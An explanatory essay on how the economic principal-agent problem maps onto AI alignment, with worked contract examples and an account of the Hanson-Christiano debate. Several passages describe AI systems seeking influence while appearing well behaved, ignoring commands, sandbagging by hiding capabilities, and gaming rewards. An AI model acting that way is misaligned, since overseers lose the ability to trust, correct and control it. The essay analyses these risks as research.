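# Adapting the Economic Principal-Agent Problem to AI Alignment

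## What is the principal-agent problem, and how was it linked to AI alignment?

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose aims differ and who knows or does things the principal cannot see. Shareholders face it with company managers, voters with elected officials, and car owners with mechanics. Economists have studied it formally since the 1970s, chiefly by asking what payment rule would lead a self-interested agent to act as the principal wishes. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Writers on alignment have described it as a principal-agent problem since at least 2014, with a machine as the agent, and more recently some have also adopted the mathematics. The economic theory assumes an agent that already has its own aims and responds to pay, which may not be true of a trained AI system.

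In a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher used the example of buying a house, which illustrates the basic terms of the principal-agent problem. A buyer with no time to look at houses hires a small search firm to view them and negotiate. The buyer is the principal and the firm is the agent. The firm will not live in the house and mostly wants its fee. Hidden action, or moral hazard, means that the buyer cannot see how many houses the firm viewed or how hard it bargained. The buyer sees only whether a suitable house turns up, which depends partly on luck. Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the firm knows something relevant that the buyer does not, such as its own skill at bargaining. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes the firm's pay depend on something the buyer can observe.

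On the standard account, the principal-agent problem requires both conflicting aims and private information. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in the textbook draft *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that an agent with different aims but no private information poses no difficulty, because the principal could write a contract that controls it perfectly. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, goes further and treats the problem as entirely one of information. Suppose the principal picks a number and both players win if the agent guesses it. The agent will usually fail even though their aims coincide. Such cases belong to what Laffont and Martimort describe as the theory of teams, older work on coordination among people with a shared objective, which left out incentives. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also arises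 with AI, where any failure raises the question of whether the system pursued a different aim or lacked information about what its principal wanted.

Agency cost and agency rent are two measures of the damage that are easy to confuse. Agency cost is the principal's total loss from delegating to an imperfect agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, includes both the losses from the agent's divergent behaviour and the expense of structuring and monitoring the agent's work. Agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted for the job. A buyer who ends up in the wrong house because the firm didn't search properly has borne an agency cost, whether or not the firm gained anything extra.

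### The standard hidden-action model

Bengt Holmström in 1979, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983, gave the hidden-action problem its usual mathematical form. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, present it as a game with a fixed order of play:

1. The principal offers a contract, which states a payment for each possible result.
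2. The agent accepts or refuses. An agent that refuses gets its outside option, the value of the best other thing it could do.
3. An agent that accepts chooses an action. The principal cannot see the choice, and the agent bears its cost.
4. A result appears. It depends on the action and on chance, so a bad result does not prove that the agent was idle.
5. The principal pays what the contract prescribes for that result.

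The principal moves first, anticipating how the agent will respond. It must also honor the contract at the last step. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court enforces the contract, and they rule out bargaining by having the principal make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Two conditions decide whether a contract works. They are simplest when the agent has only two actions, effort and no effort, and there are only two results, success and failure. Write p for the probability of success with effort and q for the smaller probability without it. Effort costs the agent c, its outside option is worth u, and the contract pays s after success and f after failure. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it:

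p·s + (1 − p)·f − c ≥ u

The incentive constraint requires that the agent do best for itself by choosing what the principal wants, here effort:

p·s + (1 − p)·f − c ≥ q·s + (1 − q)·f

Rearranging the incentive constraint gives s − f ≥ c/(p − q). Only the gap between the two payments motivates effort, so raising both by the same amount does not change the agent's incentive to work. The gap has to be wide when effort is burdensome, and also when p and q are close together, because success is then weak evidence that the agent worked. The participation constraint governs the overall level of pay.

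Most applications add a third condition, limited liability, under which neither payment may fall below zero. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) expresses it as a rule that money flows only from the principal to the agent. This condition produces the rent.

### A worked example

*Module 3*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), analyses this two-action model for an agent that is indifferent to risk and has limited liability. The house search can illustrate the model with numbers. Finding a suitable house by the end of the month is worth 100 to the buyer. The probability of finding one is 0.8 if the firm searches seriously and 0.4 if it does not. A serious search costs the firm 10. The firm's outside option is 0, and it has no savings, so the buyer cannot make it pay anything.

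If the buyer can see the firm's effort, the contract can simply pay 10 for a serious search and nothing otherwise. The payment just covers the firm's cost. The buyer expects 80 from the search and keeps 70 after paying the firm. Without a search the buyer would expect only 40, so paying for the effort leaves the buyer better off by 30 on average.

If the buyer cannot observe the firm's effort, a flat fee of 10 no longer works, because the firm can take the money without making the effort. The buyer has to pay for success instead. With a bonus b for finding a suitable house, the firm expects 0.8b − 10 if it works hard and 0.4b if it doesn't. It will work hard only if 0.8b − 10 is at least 0.4b, so b must be at least 25. (At exactly 25 the firm is indifferent, and Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.) The expected payment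 is 0.8 × 25 = 20. The search costs the firm 10, so it earns a rent of 10, and the buyer keeps 60.

The firm earns a rent of 10 because an idle firm would still succeed by luck four times in ten, and four-tenths of the 25 bonus is 10. To make work at least as attractive as idleness, the buyer must leave a working firm at least that much after the cost of its effort. If an idle firm never succeeded, success would prove effort, so a bonus of 12.5 would be enough and the rent would disappear. If an idle firm succeeded six times in ten, the bonus would have to be 50 and expected pay would be 40. The buyer would then keep an average of 40 with the bonus and 60 without it, so it would do better to offer no bonus.

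Now suppose the firm has savings and can pay the buyer 10 up front for the job. The bonus stays at 25. The firm expects 20 in bonus, less 10 for the search and 10 for the entry fee, so it gains nothing extra. It still has as much reason to search as before, because it pays the entry fee whether or not it searches. The buyer keeps 80 − 20 + 10 = 70, the same as if effort were visible. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe the extreme version as selling the firm to the agent. Here the search firm would pay 70 at the start and keep the whole 100 if it succeeded. *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a textbook chapter, concludes more generally that hidden effort alone causes no inefficiency when the agent is indifferent to risk. The rent in this example therefore depends on limited liability as well as hidden effort. It also depends on the firm having a poor outside option, because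 a firm that could earn 10 elsewhere would accept the same bonus and gain no rent from it.

Agency cost can exist without any rent. Suppose the house is worth only 40 to the buyer. If effort is visible, the buyer keeps 32 − 10 = 22. If effort is hidden, the buyer keeps 32 − 20 = 12 with the bonus contract, or 16 by paying nothing and relying on luck. The buyer therefore pays nothing and ends up 6 worse off than with visible effort, while the firm earns no rent. An argument about the size of agency rents therefore covers only part of the loss that bad delegation can cause.

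Risk produces another cost of this kind. Most people dislike uncertain pay, and a bonus makes pay uncertain. In Jiang's version with a risk-averse agent and no floor on pay, both constraints hold exactly, so the agent earns no rent. The principal still pays more than it would if effort were visible, because it must compensate the agent for the risk.

Hidden information can also create rents, but in a different way. Suppose effort is visible again, but a serious search costs some firms 10 and others only 4, and each firm knows its own cost before it signs. To be sure of hiring a firm, a buyer must offer 10, which gives a low-cost firm a rent of 6. The buyer could instead offer 4 and risk getting no search. Laffont and Martimort call this the trade-off between rent extraction and efficiency, and it does not depend on the firm being poor.

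With more than two results, the best contract pays for evidence of effort rather than for value. Dütting and colleagues give a case in which moderate effort costs the agent 1 and is equally likely to yield a result worth 1 or a result worth 7, while high effort costs 2 and yields the better result five times in six. The best contract pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for the result worth 1, even though the latter has value to the principal, because it suggests lower effort. The principal's expected payoff is 3.5 under this contract, compared with at most 3 from giving the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. To calculate the best contract, the principal must know every action open to the agent, including its cost and the probability of each result. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors in those numbers.

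### Language models in brief

Most AI systems that now take the agent's role are language models. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers first adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. In later training, often called post-training, the model produces answers or carries out tasks, and a person, a program or another model scores the results. The score becomes a reward, a number that the training process uses to make some of the model's behaviours more likely, but the model receives nothing that it could keep or spend.

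Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, observe that whatever preferences result from these training stages are often opaque, even to the people who ran them. This opacity raises concern about misalignment, a systematic difference between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants.

Software generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different answers, and a model may follow an instruction in nine runs and ignore it in the tenth.

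A model's only input at each call is its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool output. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has access to an earlier task only if something puts a record of that task back into the context. Whoever runs the software decides what goes in. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools and instructions so that it can carry out tasks in several steps, for example by editing files, running the program and reading the error message.

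### From Bostrom's two problems to formal models

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, opens its chapter on control with a section titled "Two agency problems". The first is the ordinary human problem of a sponsor who needs an AI project's developers to serve the sponsor's interests. The second is between the developers and the system they build. As LaCroix reports, Bostrom thought that "standard management techniques" would work for the first problem but that the second would need new ones. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives as a reason that developers cannot rely on watching how the system behaves. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system capable enough to recognise the test. The economic vocabulary therefore entered the discussion of AI largely as a way to show where economic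 remedies were expected to stop working.

Bostrom considered a device that an economist would recognise as a contract, which Danaher describes in an article for IEET. Developers build a system whose only final goal is to obtain tokens, secret strings of numbers that the developers hold and can destroy. The next token always supplies 99% of the satisfaction still available to the system, so distant schemes are worth almost nothing to it. If betrayal carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation carries less than 1%, the system cooperates. This is an incentive constraint that uses forfeiture instead of a bonus. Bostrom's own doubts correspond to other parts of the contract model. The system might not trust the developers, which is a commitment problem, where the principal cannot bind itself to a rule it might later prefer to break. The developers might also be unable to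 tell whether the system's results were good for them, which would leave them no sound basis for rewarding it. The scheme also presupposes that developers can give a system exactly one chosen goal, which is a large part of what alignment research is trying to achieve.

In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared AI reward functions to incomplete contracts, which do not cover every situation. In 2019 and 2020, the economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, debated whether the economic literature gives reason to expect very large agency rents from AI.

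Philosophers and economists disagreed about how closely AI alignment resembles the principal-agent problem. LaCroix argued in 2022 that the two problems have the same formal structure, though not necessarily the same solutions. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argued that the AI problem is more fundamental, because an employer hires someone who already has goals, whereas a developer has to give the agent its goals. LaCroix moved partly towards this view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which argues that people have values of their own but an AI system has only the objectives someone programmed into it, so a badly specified objective can cause trouble even with no gap in information. This argument fits a system with a hand-written objective better than it fits a language model. In Bergemann and colleagues' account, preferences emerge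 from training and stay hard to read, which makes hidden information again a major part of the problem.

Formal models came next. In 2024, Saig and colleagues proposed contracts for a problem in the market for AI services. As *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) summarises it, a provider that charges by the token may be tempted to answer with a cheaper model than the customer expects. The agent in this case is the company, and the economic theory applies with little change because companies want money. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) deals more directly with the AI itself. It compares the classical contract, with a cap on payments, to the practice of adjusting the rewards that steer a model's output.

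*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that chooses both which technology to use and how much effort to spend. In one experiment, a simulated principal could offer the agent one of 21 shares of the proceeds, and the agent chose between a smaller and a larger version of the language model Llama 3.2 to solve mathematics problems. After 3,000 rounds, the principal had settled on a share close to the theoretical prediction. Because the experimenters had already trained the agent to respond optimally to contracts, the result shows that a principal can find a good contract for an agent that behaves as the theory assumes, but not whether an ordinary language model behaves that way.

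Bergemann and colleagues (September 2026) drop the assumption that the principal knows the agent's aims or abilities. Their agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one, as when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) concerns personal assistants that work for the same person over weeks, and it treats responsiveness to a contract as something to measure before relying on it.

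The table sets the parts of the economic model beside the AI counterparts that this literature proposes or implies.

| Element of the economic model | Supposed AI counterpart | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developer, the company deploying the system, or the user | Doubtful: several parties give instructions at once, and they may disagree |
| Agent | A trained model, or a model with its tools and instructions | Doubtful: one set of parameters can run as many copies, and in some models the agent is the company |
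| The agent's own aims | Whatever tendencies training leaves in the model | Doubtful: the principal helped to produce them and may be unable to read them |
| Contract | The reward function in training, or a promise written into the context | Doubtful: a reward function alters the agent, while a contract leaves its aims alone |
| Payment | Reward | Doubtful: the model cannot keep or spend it |
| Cost of effort | Computing time and tokens | Doubtful: the bill goes to a company or a user |
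| Hidden action | Steps that nobody checks | Close, though a full record may exist that is too long to read |
| Hidden information | Unknown capabilities and aims | Close |
| Noisy result | A test score or a human rating | Close |
| Outside option and participation constraint | Refusal of a task | Doubtful: a model can decline, but it has no other employment to go to |
| Limited liability | A model owns nothing that it could forfeit | Doubtful: a trainer can make rewards as negative as it likes at no expense |
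| Commitment | A developer's promise to a model | Doubtful: no court enforces it, and the developer controls what the model reads |
| Agency rent | Resources or influence that a system gains at its principal's expense | Doubtful: the idea needs aims by which the system gains |
| Agency cost | Bad results, plus spending on monitoring | Close |

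## Does existing economic theory show that AI agents would do little harm?

Economists' models of agency give little support to predictions of an AI catastrophe, but they do not show that AI agents would be safe. Most leave out the circumstances that worry writers on AI risk, such as a principal who cannot foresee what the agent might do. The argument over how much this omission matters began in 2019, when Robin Hanson used the agency literature to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano.

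### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slower, two-part failure instead of the familiar scenario in which a malicious machine suddenly overpowers its makers.

Part one concerns goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It cannot use the same method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because it cannot quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Police forces, for example, would get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. People would notice the early failures and improve their proxies, the things they measure in place of what they care about. Eventually the system would become too complex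 for people to correct unaided, and the automated tools they used to correct it would pursue proxies too. People might grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Part two concerns systems that seek influence. Training searches through many behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for a wide range of goals. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might acquire roughly the right aims before it was capable enough to scheme. Once influence-seeking systems existed, tests for good behaviour would favour the ones that were best at appearing well behaved. These systems would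 remain useful until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, made many automated systems fail together and people could no longer recover control. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read the scenario as a claim about agency and objected that it did not fit what economists had found. Hanson thought that agency rents and what Hanson called agency failure, which is roughly agency cost, should both grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 30 of it through delegation. If a more capable agent produces 200, a proportional loss is 60, and the principal keeps 140 instead of 70. The principal would end up worse off than before only if the loss exceeded 130, more than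 four times its old level, while output doubled. Hanson knew of nothing in the academic literature that supported such disproportionate growth.

Hanson's other main argument was that economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely smart, and still find that rents and losses are modest. Researchers have identified many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal.

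Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing abler advisers, and Hanson suspected that the child does better. The human-AI relationship might still be special in some way, but Hanson thought those who say so should have to argue for it, given that a search for "principal-agent" returned 234,000 papers.

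### Ordinary rents and later harm

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether the scenario required extremely high agency rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems richer as a group. People would probably be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future. They would be worse off in absolute terms only if conflict followed. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

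Agency models measure what an agent gains from the task, but not what the agent does with those gains afterwards. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. The shooting is very bad for the principal but adds nothing to the agency rent. Modest rents are therefore compatible with part two of Christiano's scenario.

This answer works less well for part one. Advisers who manipulate investors into thinking that their money has had an effect are failing at the job the investors gave them. Hanson made this point in reply to Christiano, saying that getting what you measure instead of what you want is an agency problem, while a change in relative wealth is not. The investors bear an agency cost, whether or not the advisers earn a rent. Hanson's claim about proportional growth covered both agency costs and rents, but Carlier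 and Davidson mostly discuss rents. They accept that his reading of the original post was reasonable. They also report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who observed that since the industrial revolution societies have used more and more proxies and optimised them harder, while life has kept getting better.

An agent's pay can also grow faster than output. *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) models investors who hire managers for tasks of varying complexity. More complex tasks yield more, but a manager also has more to gain by neglecting them. In a single period of the model, an investor must pay the manager a fraction b of the yield to secure effort, and b rises with complexity. Suppose a simple task yields 100 and b is 0.1. The manager gets 10 and the investor keeps 90. If a complex task yields 120 and b is 0.3, the manager gets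 36 and the investor keeps 84, so the investor is worse off even though output is a fifth higher. Managers in the model choose complex skills because they earn more with them.

Biais and Landier also found that pay in US firms from 2010 to 2016 grew significantly more in industries where complexity had increased more, though they do not claim that complexity was the cause. Their model limits the damage, because investors can always manage their own money and will not hire anyone who would leave them with less than they could earn that way. The model is therefore a counterexample to proportional growth, but it does not support the idea of an apocalypse.

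### Would competition remove the rents?

Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise if AI systems took on more complex tasks that were harder to monitor. They expected competition to lower rents, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another skilled worker. Wei Dai, commenting on their article, asked why competition would leave any rent, since agents who wanted the job should bid against each other and accept lower pay until no rent was left. Wei Dai suggested that if rents survive only when competition is weak, they look more like monopoly rents. In response, Carlier and Davidson changed their text from saying that agents would get some rents to saying that AI agents could. They also replied that competition is almost never perfect, but this does not explain why imperfect monitoring should matter.

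Limited liability explains this. In the house search described earlier, a firm with no savings needs a bonus of 25 and earns a rent of 10. Suppose a rival, also with no savings, offers to work for a bonus of 20. The rival would expect to earn 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 if it searched seriously and 0.4 × 20 = 8 if it did not, so it would not search seriously. The buyer would keep 32 on average by hiring the rival and 60 by hiring the original firm, so the buyer turns down the cheaper offer. The rival could compete by paying for the job up front, but it has no money.

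Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, describes a similar case in which an executive expects 12.5 from a job and could get only 5 elsewhere. Other candidates would take the job for less, but the corporation refuses them because lower pay would remove the reason to work hard. Biais and Landier likewise assume that managers are plentiful and that investors make take-it-or-leave-it offers, yet managers still earn rents in their model.

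Wei Dai was therefore right that hidden action does not produce rents by itself, and Carlier and Davidson were right that rents can survive competition if agents have too little to lose. It is unclear whether a trained model has too little to lose, because its trainer sets the penalties.

Competition can also help principals by letting them compare agents. In another of Rasmusen's examples, shareholders want a manager to investigate which of two production methods is cheaper, but they see only the resulting cost. Getting the manager to investigate takes about 4,185 in expected pay if there is only one firm, but 2.72 if there is a rival firm in the same position, because the shareholders can threaten a drastic punishment if the rival finds a cheap method and their own manager does not. The two managers could defeat this scheme by agreeing not to investigate. Hanson lists coordination among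 agents as one of the things that make delegation harder, and copies of one model might coordinate easily.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single system becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers did not anticipate. The harm in this scenario comes from the delegated task itself, so agency theory ought to apply more directly. But in the vast majority of agency models, the principal knows every action open to the agent, so using one means assuming that this kind of accident cannot happen.

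A small change to the house search shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose the firm can bribe a surveyor to certify an unsuitable house, at a cost of 2, and that bribery earns the bonus 95% of the time. The firm then expects 0.95 × 25 − 2 = 21.75 from bribery and 10 from an honest search. The buyer set the bonus at 25 by comparing a serious search only with idleness, and now pays it for fraud. The buyer's loss depends on how bad the house is, and the original calculation puts no limit on it.

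Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, discussed a deadlier case. A principal, thinking only of carbon capture, rewards a system for reducing carbon dioxide. The system finds a chemical reaction that would also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He added that nobody should take the agency literature to mean that these perverse incentives cannot occur.

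Economists could add an unaware principal to their models, but Carlier and Davidson doubted that doing so would reveal much about AI accidents. They shared Garrett's reason that once the modeller has assumed a harmful action that the principal overlooks, the harm follows almost directly from the assumption. In a paper they cite, an employer does not know that a worker can raise short-term results by harming later ones, and the worker predictably does so and the employer suffers. A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and the modeller has to assume an answer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that simple terms in a system's objective would rule out harmful actions, but an agency model could not show whether those terms covered every such action. Nobody knows which actions a superintelligent system would have available either,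 so any list of them would be speculative.

Hanson was unpersuaded, because real employers and clients often overlook things, and economists would have reason to model this if it explained many real agency failures. Simple models can also be useful when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand. In Hanson's view, people who thought unawareness mattered so much should build the models.

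Economists have since published several such models, and some of the results are hard to guess in advance. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies a principal who gives an agent a list of permitted actions, such as the products that a procurement manager may buy. The products lie on a scale, and the manager always wants one higher on it than the principal does, so the principal sets an upper limit. Before the principal sets it, the manager can reveal products that the principal has not heard of. Under certain conditions, the manager does best by revealing extreme products and hiding moderate ones near the limit that a fully informed principal would choose. The principal must then set the limit either well below that point, which wastes the manager's knowledge, or above it, and chooses to set it above. Auster and Pavoni found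 a matching pattern in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Advisers offered less knowledgeable clients fewer products, and those clients perceived the products as more extreme.

In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who has not imagined how high or low a supplier's costs might be. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost supplier has reason to mention them, because the contract on offer would otherwise be useless to it. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no supplier mentions them, because all suppliers would then look worse by comparison. A principal who relies on the agent to point out gaps will therefore learn of some but not others.

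A principal can sometimes get an agent to share information by making a commitment. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) gives an example in which an investor does not know that a choice of assets could depend on the exchange rate. The best plan the investor knows of yields 3 for the investor and 2 for the broker. If the broker explains about exchange rates, the investor will switch to a plan that yields 5 for the investor and 1 for the broker, so the broker keeps quiet. Now suppose the investor promises to keep the original plan unless the broker agrees to a replacement. The best replacement that the broker will accept yields 4 for the investor and 3 for the broker, so the broker has a reason to explain. The investor gets 1 less than an informed investor would get by choosing alone.

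These results weaken the argument that we can learn nothing from models of an unaware principal, but they don't help much with catastrophic accidents. Auster and Pavoni's principal permits only actions she can name, so the agent cannot take an unknown one. Auster and Pavoni acknowledge that a principal who listed only forbidden actions would be exposed to unknown ones. Piermont's broker can withhold information but cannot override the investor's choice. Other economists have designed contracts that guarantee the principal a minimum payoff even when some of the agent's actions are unknown, but such a guarantee still depends on assumptions about how much harm those actions could do.

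### A principal less able than the agent

Many AI risk scenarios centre on an agent that is more intelligent than its principal, but economists have seldom modelled this. After an extensive search that included conversations with contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that researchers could limit the principal's rationality but mostly had not, because their questions did not require it. Economists who study limited rationality usually model a consumer or worker as the agent and a more sophisticated firm as the principal.

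This undercuts Hanson's argument from perfectly rational agents, because the same models usually assume a perfectly rational principal too. A principal who understands the situation can always decline to delegate, so having the option to delegate cannot leave the principal worse off on average. The house buyer can keep 40 on average by offering no bonus, and a correctly calculated contract never leaves the buyer with less. Losses in these models are therefore modest in large part because the principal is competent. The models also cannot show what happens as agents become smarter, because they fix the agent's rationality at its maximum.

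Christiano argued that economists would treat a gap in intelligence much like a gap in information, since a principal who cannot work something out is in the same position as one who was never told. Hanson replied that only certain information causes agency problems, chiefly information about the agent's ability and effort, and he saw no reason to expect smarter agents to have much more of that information. He also said that models with a less rational principal do not show hugely increased rents. There are few such models, so their results are weak evidence either way.

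A later model suggests that the effect depends on what the principal fails to notice. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022), the principal must spend resources to observe the workers. When output became harder to observe, the principal was less certain who was able, paid more on average to be safe, and ended up worse off, while the workers gained. When effort became harder to observe, the workers lost. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic delegation models assume the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from its own, which is unrealistic for AI.

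The child monarch example addresses the same question without a model, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with historical cases. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) lists Edward V of England, whose protector Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, a ten-year-old whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Hanson answered that a few examples do not show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a better test would be whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, but nobody in the exchange had the figures. Another commenter thought the average was the wrong measure because one disastrous agent might be enough.

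Christiano gave a different reply to the example. He argued that the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to advisers at home to keep up. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, and the child still loses influence. Carlier and Davidson make a related point about war, when a principal might knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe that falls mostly on other people. The freedom to decline such a risk protects only the principal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines these wider losses with a model of misaligned agents in a market.

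### Who enforces the contract?

Armstrong used the deposed kings to argue more broadly that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, where courts or rivals punish flagrant abuse. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions being able to detect and punish abuse by powerful AI systems, which Armstrong thought nobody could count on. Hanson replied that plenty of work on agency, including in law and political science, does not assume enforceable contracts.

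Carlier and Davidson considered enforcement a real limitation, but less serious than the principal's ignorance or lesser ability. They found the standard assumption that agreements can be enforced plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful systems do the enforcing. They also argued that people would promptly stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. That last claim is optimistic, since in Christiano's scenario the systems behave well until it is too late to stop using them. Economists have models of agreements that hold without a court because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Carlier and Davidson doubted that these models would help, because an AI system strong enough to ignore the police would gain little from continuing to deal with people.

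One commenter on their article thought that Armstrong's objection missed the point, because people will mostly delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motivations, without drawing up a legal agreement. The "contract" is then the system's motivation, and the system enforces it by acting on it. Carlier and Davidson replied that an economist would treat motivation as part of the agent's preferences and enforcement as a separate assumption.

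The commenter is right that an AI system needs no court to make it pursue its own aims. But if those aims are what the principal intended, there is no conflict for a contract to manage, and if they differ, the system will reliably pursue the wrong thing. The reply therefore replaces the problem of enforcement with the problem of whether training can give a system the motivation its developers intend. Armstrong's objection still applies wherever people rely on threats or promises to control a system whose aims differ from theirs.

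### The burden of argument

Carlier and Davidson wrote that Hanson took the literature to be strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson objected that he had only said who should bear the burden of argument. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) lends it some support. The paper lists features of AI agents that matter for contracts, such as private information about their own objectives, and notes that each may also arise with human agents or firms, although the combination is especially natural for AI. Someone who expects AI to be radically different should therefore be able to name the assumption of existing theory that fails.

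Carlier and Davidson also argued that agency models are brittle. They quoted the textbook *Contract Theory*, which concedes that very few general results exist about the form of the best contract, and inferred that findings from one setting may not carry over to another. Hanson called this a standard complaint that critics could make against any theory in any field. That is a fair reply to the general charge of brittleness, but it does not answer the specific point about unknown actions. Models that assume the principal knows every action cannot include a catastrophe caused by an overlooked one, however many papers use them.

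The agency literature predicts neither that AI will cause a catastrophe nor that it will be safe. Existing models are most informative about routine work by systems of roughly human ability, where the principal can list what the agent might do and can stop delegating if the results are poor. Even in these cases, losses can grow faster than output in Biais and Landier's model.

Carlier and Davidson still thought that new agency models could be useful, except perhaps for extreme scenarios like Bostrom's. Hanson and Christiano agree that an AI system's owners would normally take what it earns, so AI systems would get rich through agency rents, if at all. A model of how those rents vary with monitoring, task complexity and competition would therefore help show how much influence the systems could build up. It would first have to define a rent for an agent that draws no wage. Carlier and Davidson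 suggest computing power that a system could use for its own purposes, but point out that a system switched off after each task may be unable to keep anything for later. They also recommend studying the history of enslaved people who earned rents. Rasmusen notes that slaveowners in the American South sometimes paid wages, though the law didn't require it, because they could not get careful work such as carpentry without offering something in return.

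## Which assumptions fail when an agent is trained instead of hired?

A contract relies on what the agent already wants, whereas training changes what the agent tends to do. Six assumptions therefore fail, at least in part, for present language models: that the agent has preferences before the contract, can refuse it, dislikes effort, and values the payment, and that the principal can punish the agent and knows its preferences. The assumption about payment matters most, because reward changes a model whether or not the model wants the reward.

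### How reward acts in training

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make whatever the model just did more or less likely, depending on the reward. A toy case shows the arithmetic. A model has two possible actions, A and B, and a single adjustable parameter θ. This parameter is a logit, a raw score that a formula converts into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

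When θ is 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The model samples an action, a person or program scores it, and the training software then changes θ by this amount:

step size × reward × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the sampled action's probability rises with θ. It equals 1 − P(A) if the model samples A and −P(A) if it samples B. A reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, sampling A moves θ from 0 to 0.5 and raises the probability of A to about 0.62, while sampling B moves θ from 0 to −0.5 and lowers the probability of A to about 0.38.

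In this example, the reward is a multiplier in a calculation that the software performs after the model acts. Nobody promised the model anything, and it need not value the reward or have information about it.

The house search described earlier shows how far this is from a contract. Suppose a developer trains a model to choose between searching seriously, which succeeds 80% of the time, and idling, which succeeds 40% of the time. Success earns a reward of b. If P is the current probability of searching, the average change in the logit at each step is

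P × (1 − P) × (0.8b − 0.4b)

Any positive b pushes the model towards searching. The hired firm would not search for a bonus below 25, because searching cost it 10. The training formula has no such cost unless the developer adds one. If the developer subtracts 10 from the reward whenever the model searches, perhaps to reflect the computing bill, the last bracket becomes 0.4b − 10 and the threshold is again 25.

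One result from contract theory still holds in training. The average update depends only on the gap between average rewards, just as the firm's motivation depended only on the gap between payments. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, although it makes individual updates larger and training noisier.

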